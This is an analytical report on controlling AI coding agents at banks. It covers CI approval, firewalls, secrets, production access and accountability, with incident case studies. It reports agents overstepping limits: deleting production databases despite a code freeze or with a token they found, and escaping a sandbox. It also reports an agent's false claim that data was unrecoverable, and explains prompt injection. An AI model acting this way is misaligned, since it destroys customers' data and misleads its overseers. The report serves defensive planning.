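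The agent's code can still run with all that access, even if nobody gives the agent a new permission. Tests are programs, and the pipeline runs the versions in the agent's branch on a machine with more access than the agent's own session has. Suppose the agent adds a test that saves the service's settings to a file, to help engineers investigate failures. The file contains nothing sensitive when the test runs in the agent's session, but in the pipeline it could contain the key to the test network, and anyone allowed to download the test results could read it.

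### GitHub's wait before the pipeline runs

GitHub calls a pipeline's sets of instructions "workflows". They don't start when the cloud agent pushes its branch and opens a pull request. A person with write access first reviews the changes. GitHub advises paying particular attention to changes in the workflow files, because these could alter what the pipeline does and which secrets it requests. The person then clicks "Approve and run workflows", and the workflows run with whatever access they have. If the agent pushes a correction, the workflows wait for approval again.

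This approval is separate from approving the pull request and requires only write access, so the engineer who gave the agent the task can presumably start the pipeline alone. Somebody has to look at the code before it runs, but that person may not be independent of the request.

Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to let Copilot's workflows run immediately, without waiting for approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the default treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, which protects secrets but delays the test results. GitHub doesn't say how much time the new option saves. If the tests take 10 minutes and an engineer takes 40 minutes to notice each approval request, a change that needs three runs takes 150 minutes with approval and 30 without it. When approval is required, an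 agent that finishes in the evening might have to wait until morning.

The gain from skipping approval may be smaller in practice, because the agent can already run many tests in its own session. The tests left for the pipeline are likely to be those that need secrets or connections the session lacks, and unreviewed code can do the most harm when running those tests. GitHub warns that without approval, such code may gain write access to the repository or reach the pipeline's secrets.

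GitHub also relies on the wait to keep workflows from running automatically when one automation triggers another. Customers can set up automations that start the cloud agent on a schedule or in response to an event, and a pull request from one automation could be the event that starts the next.

A bank should probably keep the default approval requirement wherever a pipeline has secrets or can write to the repository. Skipping approval adds little risk if the tests need neither secrets nor write access. A bank could also split a pipeline so that quick tests without secrets start immediately, while anything that needs a secret waits at the kind of approval gate GitHub offers for releases. Because the setting applies to the whole repository, the bank would have to move the secrets behind that gate before changing it.

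Cognition's GitHub guide mentions no similar wait for Devin. Devin works as a regular contributor, so its changes would presumably start the pipeline as a colleague's do, unless the bank adds a gate.

### Temporary machines

GitHub creates a new machine for each of its cloud agent's sessions and destroys the machine afterwards. Each Devin session starts from a fresh copy of a snapshot, a saved machine with the repositories, tools and settings in place. Nothing that happens in the session changes the snapshot. Cognition warns that a cryptographic key created during a session to sign Devin's commits disappears when the session ends.

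If each session starts on a new machine, a faulty tool that an agent installed or a client's file that it left in a temporary folder doesn't carry over to the next session. NVIDIA recommends limiting how long a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) is kept, so that code and secrets don't build up in it. Deleting the machine doesn't retrieve anything the agent has already sent elsewhere, though.

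A mistake in the snapshot affects every session that starts from it. Cognition removes secrets before it saves a snapshot, according to Devin's configuration reference, but a command that copies a secret into a configuration file could leave the secret in the snapshot. Cognition also suggests asking Devin to propose a configuration for its own environment, which a person then approves. That approval deserves as much care as a code review, because all later sessions depend on the configuration.

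### Internet access

A firewall limits Copilot's internet access by default. GitHub always allows the connections Copilot needs to work with GitHub, and a recommended list also allows public sources of operating-system software, programming packages and a few other necessities. If Copilot tries to reach any other address, GitHub blocks the attempt and adds a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command that tried to reach it.

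The recommended list is probably too permissive for a bank because it lets the agent install libraries directly from a public store, and installing a library can run code that outside programmers wrote. The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends installing libraries in a controlled build step instead of the agent's session. The framework is part of a wider set of guidance that FINOS members developed, and the third version of that guidance is dated October 26 (FINOS, 2026). The guidance describes what firms should do, so it isn't evidence that any particular bank does it.

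Since April, administrators have been able to set one firewall policy for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent across all of an organisation's repositories, according to *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). They can turn the firewall on everywhere, turn off the recommended list of allowed addresses, add their own addresses and stop individual repositories from adding more. By default, each repository still decides for itself. A bank could allow only its internal store of approved packages, which would resemble Citi's 2025 rule against fetching code from the web.

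The bank has to enter the address of that store carefully, because when an administrator enters a domain, the firewall also allows its subdomains. Entering the bank's main domain could therefore open many internal services at once. Entering a full web address instead can restrict the agent to a single folder.

GitHub says the firewall covers programs that the agent starts from the command line, but not the setup steps that run beforehand or the Model Context Protocol servers that connect the agent to outside tools. It also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, got around its sandbox's restrictions and opened a public pull request on GitHub. A bank should therefore assume that limits on outbound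 traffic will sometimes fail, and put nothing on the machine that it can't risk leaking.

Cognition's guide to Devin's environment describes no comparable firewall, though Devin may have one that the guide leaves out. A bank shouldn't assume that a fresh machine has restricted connections. A fresh machine limits what remains after a session, but a bank also needs a firewall to limit where data can go during it.

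If a bank hosts Devin's sessions itself, it needs to restrict internal connections too. E2B, which supplies machines for such sessions, advertises that Devin can reach services available only inside the customer's private network. A firewall that blocked only the public internet would leave those services open to the agent.

### Secrets in a session

According to Devin's guide to credentials, users can save a secret for their whole organisation, for their own sessions, for one repository or for a single session. A secret saved for the organisation is available in all its future sessions, and every member can use it and, by default, change or delete it. When Devin asks for a password during a session, the option to save it for future sessions may already be selected, so an engineer in a hurry could accidentally save a password meant for one session.

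Devin supplies each secret only to the commands and tools that need it, which reduces accidental exposure. But one of those commands may be a test that Devin wrote, and a faulty test could still misuse the secret. NVIDIA recommends a stricter approach, where other software inserts the secret where it is needed and the agent never has it. Cognition offers a setting that requires approval before each use of an organisation's or person's secret, but it is off by default.

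Users can also attach a note to a secret. One of Cognition's examples tells Devin to use a key only in production, never in a test environment. The note doesn't stop the key from working in a test environment. FINOS calls rules that exist only in an agent's instructions "guidance, not enforcement". A bank should issue separate keys for each environment and configure its systems to reject keys issued for a different one.

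FINOS recommends tighter limits on AI-written code than Copilot or Devin sets by default. Builds and tests should run as short-lived jobs with no secrets and only the network connections the firm has specifically allowed. Each job returns proposed changes or a test report, and a separate step applies the changes. A test that has to log in to a service could use a stand-in that accepts a made-up key. Tests that can't do this could wait to run in the pipeline until a person has read the code.

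If the AI model also runs inside the bank, the sandbox doesn't need a connection to an AI company. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) summarises a meeting that FINOS held in London in June for about 50 technology executives and AI specialists. Participants in the meeting's security session favoured running models locally to keep control of data. The report adds that sandboxed open models let banks automate bug fixes, and that two-thirds to three-quarters of AI-generated patches are good enough for production. That figure is only a rough indication, because the report summarises a largely anonymous discussion. Even if it is right, at least a quarter of the patches aren't good enough, and a sandbox doesn't identify which ones.

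### When a file or ticket misleads an agent

A language model receives both its task and the material it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a file for part of its instructions. Security specialists call it prompt injection when somebody plants such a sentence deliberately. Text written in good faith can also cause trouble. For example, an old guide in the payments repository might tell developers to run a final test on a shared system that somebody has since connected to the live network. An agent might follow the guide without checking whether it was still current, which a new colleague might think to ask.

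GitHub filters some of this text. It removes hidden messages, and the cloud agent never receives comments from people without write access. Automations ignore events these people trigger unless the customer chooses otherwise, and customers can limit which tools each automation may use. These measures mainly protect against strangers. They are less useful against a malicious instruction that is visible in a file the agent has good reason to read, such as the installation guide for a new library. A filter can't easily distinguish that instruction from a legitimate one, because following written instructions is much of the agent's job.

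Limits on access reduce the harm from an agent's mistake, whatever caused it. Imagine that a software library's guide asks users to send a diagnostic report to its maintainers, and two agents misunderstand the guide in the same way and try to send one. The first agent has a single repository, no secrets and a connection only to the bank's package store, so its attempt fails and the reviewer sees a warning. The second has open internet access and a key to the payment network, and it leaks the key in its report.

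The bank also has to keep agents that share a project apart. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* recommends security boundaries between agents so that a compromised or faulty one can't affect the rest. In its separate catalogue of cloud controls, FINOS adds that an agent's permissions must not expand during a session unless somebody explicitly authorises it again.

NVIDIA is similarly strict about exceptions to a sandbox's rules, and wants a person to approve each one so that a single approval doesn't cover later attempts. But an engineer who has to approve 30 connections in an afternoon may stop reading the requests. A bank can reduce that risk by working out the necessary connections before the session starts, so that further requests are rare enough to get attention.

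JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* takes a similar view of agents' access. The July 2026 paper replies to a request from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, for comments on the responsible use of AI. It suggests that firms consider restricting where an agent runs and limiting its outside connections to those its purpose requires. It also advises against automatically trusting the content an agent retrieves, and lists indirect prompt injection, in which that content contains the misleading text, among the risks to watch for.

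JPMorgan's letter, which is about agents in general, opposed requiring any specific technical control in all cases. FINOS's *Response to Consultation* proposed a more definite baseline for agents, including their own machine identities, lists of permitted tools, human approval checkpoints and records of tool use. Neither reply describes how a bank has configured its coding agents.

### Test data and test systems

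Tests also need records to work on. A bank can mask copies of real records by replacing names, account numbers and other identifying details, or it can generate synthetic records for invented customers. Either is safer than giving the agent real customer data, because the agent reads its test results and an error message may include the record that caused the problem. That record could then reach the company that runs the AI model and remain in the session's history.

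Masked records may still identify somebody. A payment of £48,217.36 to a particular school on a known date could identify a parent, even without a name. Masking can also break a test if it gives the same customer different made-up numbers in the payments and fraud databases, because the programs can no longer match the records. Synthetic records avoid the privacy problem but tend to be too tidy and may leave out unusual cases, such as a discontinued type of account.

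For a migration, the most useful comparison may therefore require real past accounts. A bank could run the comparison in a closed environment and return only the number of mismatches and a masked description of each. This fits FINOS's advice that only limited, checked data should leave a sandboxed job. The agent would have less information to help it find the cause of a mismatch, so an engineer who is allowed to see customer records might have to investigate the hardest cases.

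An agent with no production login can still affect production if its test system is connected to live services, even when the test data is good. A test of a payment reminder could send real messages if it uses the bank's live email service and the test data contains real addresses. If the test system shares a login service with production, a thousand simulated logins might slow down the service for real customers.

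The bank should check what each test system can reach, directly or through other systems. Separate keys for test and production help, but the bank should also block network traffic from test systems to production, so that one misplaced key can't be used to move money. If a test needs production data, a scheduled job can copy approved data into the test system without giving that system a connection to production.

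Cutting the connection makes tests less realistic in some ways, but it lets engineers create failures they could never cause on a live network. For the payments upgrade, they could make the stand-in network respond too slowly to one payment in 100. The new library would then send ten of 1,000 made-up payments twice, and a test comparing the number of instructions with the number of payments would fail before the agent opened its pull request.

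## Should an agent have any access to production?

Tests can't reproduce everything that happens on a live payment network, so some faults appear only after release. An agent with access to production could help engineers find and repair them, but one wrong command could delete customers' records or send a payment twice. A bank can probably get much of this help with much less risk by leaving changes to people and letting the agent read a filtered copy of the live system's logs (the records a program writes of what it is doing). Letting an agent change live systems is harder to justify, except perhaps for one approved task at a time.

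### Four levels of access

| Level | Main benefit | Worst plausible error | How a bank can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The agent's commands can't reach live systems | A person releases a faulty change that the agent wrote | No production secrets on the agent's machine and no network connection to production |
| Reading logs | Faster diagnosis | Customer data leaks, or engineers act on a wrong diagnosis | A login that can only read, connected to a filtered copy of the logs |
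| Temporary access for one approved task | Faster repair | The approved command is wrong and, for example, resends a day's payments | A credential that permits one action on one service, works only after a person approves it, and soon expires |
| Standing power to change live systems | Repair at any hour without waiting for a person | The agent deletes a database and its backups, or moves money, before anybody notices | Limits on which systems the agent can change, delayed deletion, and backups it can't reach |

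An agent with no access to production can still harm it, because people release the code the agent writes. In the payments example, the agent never touched the live service. A pipeline that releases merged changes automatically would give the agent another indirect route to production.

Temporary access depends on what the approver sees in the request. An approver can easily judge "Restart the payments service", but may not know that a command to delete a storage unit identified only by a string of letters and numbers would delete the customer database. A deletion request should therefore give the unit's name, the programs that use it and the date of the last backup.

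When an agent has standing power to act, nobody has to approve its actions beforehand, so the bank relies on limiting or undoing the damage. A delay before deletions take effect protects stored records, but it doesn't help with a payment that has already reached another bank.

### Replit, July 2025

The best-known failures happened outside banking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which creates software from a user's description. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

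The agent could delete the data because the app used a single database for both testing and live customers. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour.

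The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. The Stack quoted Replit documentation that already described a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) that included database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones. SaaStr thought this addressed the main problem but doubted that another promised feature, a planning mode that makes no changes, would enforce a code freeze.

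Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The user's approval is still important, because changes to the structure of the test database reach production when the user publishes a new version and approves them, and some of those changes can destroy data. For example, if the user renames a table and doesn't confirm the new name when asked, Replit drops the data in it.

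### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The facts of the second case are in dispute. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Reuters summary in The Standard. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people and reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

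Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company said the incident briefly interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries. Amazon did not describe how it restored the service, but said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

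Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon gave a slightly different reply, saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be accurate if something went wrong in an internal system.

The two accounts of the December event can be reconciled, despite the tone of Amazon's rebuttal. Kiro may have chosen a destructive repair, and the engineer's role may have allowed it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. The statement leaves open whether the engineer approved this action or had turned off the requests. If the engineer approved it, the approval didn't prevent the mistake. Either way, a role without permission to delete the environment would have blocked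 the command, whether Kiro or a person had chosen it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database on April 24, 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when a login there failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

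The agent found a token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. One command deleted the volume, and apparently its backups, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, and the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

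Railway later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands from programs took effect immediately. The company extended the delay to those commands.

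Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he conceded that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the limits he lists restrict where a token works, but Crane wanted to restrict what it could do, with a token that could only manage web addresses. Crane's complaint has some force even if Abdelwahab is right about the options, because a token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production database.

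### Instructions and missing credentials

Lemkin's warnings failed because an instruction influences only what an agent attempts, while permissions decide whether the attempt succeeds. An order to leave production alone is only part of the text that a language model reads, and the model may ignore it when an error message seems to call for a fix. Crane drew the same conclusion about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, writing that they are "advisory, not enforcing". Bytebase, which sells database tools and so benefits from this argument, recommends enforcing a freeze at the database, where the agent can't change the rule.

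An agent can also try to follow an instruction to stay away from production and fail because it doesn't know which systems are production. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that explanation is right, a stronger warning about production might not have prevented the deletion.

Written rules have gaps as well. One rule that the PocketOS agent quoted forbade destructive commands to git, the program that manages a repository's history. Deleting a database violates the intent of that rule but not its wording. Withholding the database credentials works however the rules are worded, because the database rejects every command from an agent that can't log in.

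Withholding a credential works only if the agent can't find it elsewhere. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent the Railway token for its task, but the token was on a machine it could search. A bank should therefore look for production secrets in every file the agent can open, and then try to reach production from the agent's machine to confirm that the attempt fails.

Instructions can still reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful, and they cover matters that permissions can't easily express, such as asking before choosing between two acceptable repairs. But a bank should not depend on an instruction to prevent a deletion it couldn't tolerate.

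### An agent with an engineer's login

Like branch protection, a live system can't distinguish an engineer from an agent using the engineer's login, so the agent can do whatever that login allows. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system accepted the PocketOS deletion for the same reason. The request carried a valid token, as one from an ordinary release program would.

This matters most for engineers who repair live systems, because they need more access than their colleagues. An engineer might use production for two hours a month but have a login that works all the time. A coding agent that runs under that login for 100 hours a month can reach production for all 100.

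The bank can give the engineer a second login for production that expires after each repair and is kept off the agent's machine. The agent can then work under an account with no production rights. This is less convenient because the engineer has to request access before each repair, which adds minutes of delay during an outage. The bank could reduce that delay by preparing approvals for common repairs in advance.

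Short-lived access also limits the harm from a forgotten token. Railway now offers agents a connection that keeps no tokens on the user's disk and reaches only the projects the user selects. An agent could still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he says that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Agents in outage repair

During an outage, delay causes harm too. A payments service that handles 600 payments a minute and sends 1% of them twice makes six wrong payments every minute. If an agent with access to the logs finds the cause in five minutes, and an engineer would have taken 35, the agent could prevent 180 wrong payments. Outages also tend to involve several programs at once, and an agent can search all their logs while engineers are still joining the call.

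The saving is smaller if engineers can stop the damage before they understand its cause. When the trouble starts right after a release, they can often reinstall the previous version and investigate later. An agent helps more when no recent release explains the fault, or when the new version has changed the database so much that the previous version no longer works with it.

Railway sells an agent for this kind of work. According to Abdelwahab, it diagnoses failed deployments, proposes repairs through pull requests and holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them. He says Railway tests it continuously but gives no figures for how often its diagnoses are right.

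The Kiro case may have begun as a repair. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an account in which engineers let the agent resolve an issue. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to fix a test system, and it can clear up problems nobody understands. In production, it turns a partial fault into a complete outage until the rebuild is finished.

### Whether reading logs is enough

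Read-only access provides most of the benefit if diagnosis takes up most of the outage. In a hypothetical one-hour outage, diagnosis takes 40 minutes, agreeing on a repair takes 10 and carrying it out takes 10. An agent that cuts diagnosis to 10 minutes saves 30 minutes. Letting it carry out the repair as well might save another five, so read-only access would provide 30 of the 35 minutes saved, or about 86%.

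Faster diagnosis hardly helps when the cause is obvious but nobody is there to act. If a disk fills up with old log files at 3 a.m., the delay comes from waking an engineer. The bank can avoid that delay by writing a script that only deletes old log files and having ordinary monitoring software start it, which fixes the problem without giving an agent general power over the server.

Read-only access to logs still carries risks. A payments log may contain names, account numbers and the messages people attach to their payments. If an outside company hosts the agent's model, that data leaves the bank. Logs sometimes contain secrets as well. A program may record a whole failed request, including its token, and an agent that finds a working token could use it to do more than read.

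Customers also write some of the text in a payments log, so someone could put an instruction to the agent in a payment's message field. An agent with read-only access couldn't make a payment in response, but the instruction could still lead it to a wrong diagnosis.

A bank can reduce these risks by choosing which fields the agent's copy contains. To diagnose the double payments, the agent would need a random number for each payment, the times the service sent the payment and the network's replies, but not the customer's name or account. Choosing permitted fields is safer than removing sensitive ones afterwards, because a filter can miss an account number that a customer typed into a message. Some faults depend on customer data, such as one that affects only names with accents, and an engineer may have to examine those records personally.

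Some commercial products can already restrict access to logs. Railway, for example, lets administrators hide a production environment's logs and settings from other team members. But those members can still start a release by pushing code, so the restriction protects confidentiality better than it protects the live service.

If an agent needs to read a live database as well as logs, Replit's use of a separate read-only copy is sensible, because a badly written query can't slow down the database customers are using. The copy still contains whatever customer data the bank puts in it, and it may briefly lack the latest changes, which could matter in an outage that started a few seconds ago.

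Engineers also have to check what the agent tells them. Lemkin could have lost his data permanently by believing the agent's claim about the rollback. A bank's engineers should practise restoring a database themselves, so that they know whether it works before an outage and don't have to ask an agent during one.

### What companies and banks allow

Surveys suggest large companies are cautious about letting agents act, but they don't specifically cover coding agents in production. PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025) found that 43% of surveyed finance chiefs whose firms used or were piloting agents would grant "moderate" system access, and none would grant substantial or full access. "Moderate" meant agents could use internal directories and carry out tasks with human approval.

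The 43% represents three of seven firms. In July 2025, PYMNTS telephoned 60 chief financial officers at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and only seven of their firms (11.7%) were using or piloting agents. The questions covered agents for work such as financial planning and reporting, and a chief financial officer may not decide what programmers' tools can access.

A more recent PYMNTS study, from November 2026, found much wider adoption. It found that 89% of large companies used agents, while 78% would limit them to reading company directories and 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The two studies may have asked different kinds of executives, so they don't establish that permission has become rarer. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* reports that in an earlier survey of 60 senior technology executives,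 conducted in May, every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up. No company in any sector surveyed fully allowed agents to act by themselves.

The restrictions that banks have described don't settle whether agents should have production access either. *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes Goldman's October rule as limiting coding tools to "engineers only". The report doesn't specify which systems the tools may reach, and engineers are more likely than traders to have logins for live systems.

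Citi's rule, as Griffiths described it in 2025, was closer to a production ban because it did not allow agents to deploy code. But the rule he described was narrower than a ban on all access, so an engineer who gave an agent production logs to help diagnose a fault would not have broken it.

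## Who is accountable when agent-written code fails?

Deutsche Bank gives AI coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS. Martin Reeves, who heads the bank's engineering platforms, states the rule slightly more broadly in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking* (2026), writing that developers "remain accountable for every line of code that is implemented". He adds that the bank never allows them to deploy AI-generated code without review.

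This rule settles who inside the bank has to explain a change, but not which executive answers to the supervisor, what the bank owes its customers, or what it can recover from the tool's vendor. A developer who has to explain a fault may owe customers nothing, while the bank may have to repay them in full even if the vendor pays nothing.

### A named owner for each change

A developer who expects to answer for a change has a good reason to read it first, and colleagues know whom to call when it fails. An agent can't take over this role. It can explain its code, but the explanation may be false. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told a customer that he couldn't recover his data.

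The rule as PYMNTS words it suits assistants better than agents. An agent usually makes the commit itself, so under a literal reading no developer may be responsible for the code. Reeves' wording avoids this gap because it covers every line that goes into use, but it doesn't specify whether the accountable developer is the one who requested the change or the one who approved it. In July 2026 Reeves described the bank as still preparing for more advanced agents, so the bank may have decided this since.

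The rule also becomes harder to follow as the tools improve. Reeves reports that within a year, developers went from saving 1.5–2.5 hours a week to seeing tenfold gains on some tasks. Suppose a task used to take ten hours to write and one hour to check. If the writing becomes ten times as fast, checking grows from about 9% of the work to half of it, and a developer who wants to show a large gain will be tempted to check less. Reeves adds that AI models now help materially with code review, so a developer may have to answer for code written by one model and approved by another.

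A more serious objection is that the bank may blame somebody who couldn't have caught the error. Suppose Tom, the reviewer in the earlier examples, joined the lending team last month and has ten minutes to review a change to how the team calculates interest. If he misses a mistake and the bank treats him as the cause, it will probably send him on a course and still give the next reviewer only ten minutes.

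The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI.) According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether the people overseeing an AI system in higher-consequence uses have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. That test would help in Tom's case. He had the authority to reject the change, but he didn't know the interest rules and didn't have time to learn them. Whoever assigned him the review should have to explain that.

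A bank could keep a clear owner, as Deutsche Bank does, while also letting reviewers decline changes they don't understand and recording who assigned each review and how many others the reviewer had that day. Because agents add to reviewers' work so quickly, a reviewer's workload may explain more failures than the reviewer's identity does.

### How Devin's settings change the record

Holding developers responsible for the code they commit requires a reliable record of who committed it. Git stores two names with every commit, the author who wrote the change and the committer who saved it. Normally they are the same person. Cognition lets customers choose how Devin fills in these names. A separate setting, "Open PRs as", determines whose name is on the pull request.

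Cognition's guide identifies the committer in each of the six modes in the table. The author in each is inferred from the mode's name. The last column shows how each mode could mislead someone reading the commit history.

| Mode | Author | Committer | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin only | Devin | Devin | Nobody at the bank asked for the change |
| Co-authored (Devin + you) | Devin, with the user as co-author | Devin | The user wrote part of the code |
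| You as author, Devin as committer | The user | Devin | The user wrote the code |
| Devin as author, you as committer | Devin | The user | The user checked the code before saving it |
| Co-authored (you + Devin) | The user, with Devin as co-author | The user | The user wrote most of the code |
| You only | The user | The user | No agent took part |

By default, each user chooses a mode, so engineers who use Devin in the same way can leave different kinds of record. If a bank discovered that Devin had been making a particular mistake and searched for Devin's name to find every change that might contain it, the search would miss the work of anyone who had chosen "You only". An enterprise administrator can impose one mode on everybody, but Cognition doesn't offer this control to organisations that aren't part of an enterprise.

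Git doesn't verify the author's or committer's name, so a bank may want commits to carry a cryptographic signature. GitHub marks a signed commit as "Verified" if the signature matches the committer. Cognition's instructions for Devin use one shared key that belongs to a dedicated account, and this setup works only in the modes where Devin is the committer. The mark then shows that the commit came from somebody with that key, but not which engineer gave Devin the task or whether anyone read the result.

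"Co-authored (Devin + you)" is probably the best choice for a bank because it works with the shared signature and names both the agent and the user. The bank should still record the requester's name elsewhere, since a commit can't show whether the user wrote a detailed request or clicked a button.

### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to trace how a fault got from a request to the live service. The OCC's framework refers to keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The table illustrates how that idea applies to a coding agent, but it does not come from the OCC.

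| Record | What it helps establish | How the bank can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who wanted the change, and why | A scheduled task started the agent, or the commit names only Devin |
| Agent version | Which other changes may contain the same mistake | The vendor updates the model and nobody notes the date |
| Instructions | Whether the agent misread a clear request or followed a wrong one | Somebody edits the ticket or a file the agent relied on |
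| Commits | Which lines changed, and in what order | Somebody combines or rewrites the commits before merging |
| Approver | Who accepted the change, and which version they saw | The agent adds a commit after the approval, or uses an engineer's login |
| Release | When the code went live, and on which machines | A script installs the code without recording where |

The agent's version is probably the easiest of these to overlook. With ordinary software, an engineer can often reproduce a fault by running the same version again. Steptoe notes that the OCC, in its framework, recognises a difficulty with AI systems, whose output can vary and whose behaviour can change with a new model, new instructions or a supplier's modifications. If an investigator gives Devin the same ticket six months later and gets correct code, that doesn't show the ticket was clear the first time. The investigator needs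 a record of the original session, including the model, the harness, the standing instructions and the files the agent read.

Much of this record may be on the vendor's computers. A bank should arrange to copy it and keep the copy for as long as the code is in use, because a small error in an interest calculation can go unnoticed for years. The copies need the same access limits as the code they contain.

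### Knight Capital's missed server

No published enforcement case appears to concern code that an agent wrote for a bank, so the nearest precedents involve ordinary software. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a faulty software release. The SEC, the American markets regulator, describes what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

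Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight added new code that reused an on/off setting. The setting had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When customers' orders reached that server on August 1, the setting turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped trading once an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 orders.

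Knight had a chance to prevent this. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then made things worse while attempting a repair, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, so the old function began running there too. Reverting to an earlier version is usually a sensible first step in an outage, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

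The SEC brought its case against the firm, Knight. It described the technician's mistake but concentrated on the lack of a written procedure requiring a second technician to check the release. The SEC thought such a procedure could have prevented the event. According to an SEC summary (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost on the trades.

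The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", although nobody there had intended to send the orders. The SEC's order explains that in this area of law, the word means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. A bank whose coding agent caused a failure probably couldn't avoid a similar finding by pointing out that the harm was unintended.

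The Knight case suggests that a regulator will ask which check should have caught an agent's mistake and why the bank didn't have it. It also shows how a reasonable-looking edit can go wrong in old software. An agent that needed an on/off setting could easily reuse one that seemed to have no purpose, as Knight's programmers did.

However, the rule that Knight broke applies to brokers with direct access to markets, so it wouldn't cover a bank's account fees. The rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls each year, and the SEC found Knight's certificate defective because it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Most bank software has no equivalent certificate. The SEC also found several other failures, including the lack of an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, so the order doesn't establish that one missing review would have led to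 a penalty. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

British supervisors can also act against individual executives. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, later fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 if he hadn't settled.

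The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) traces the technical problems largely to configuration, capacity and coding. TSB had hired SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, to build and run the platform. The PRA fined Abarca for how he oversaw SABIS, which was his responsibility, and not for a coding error. Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter drew on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which contained caveats. The PRA considered parts of the letter statements of good intention rather than fact.

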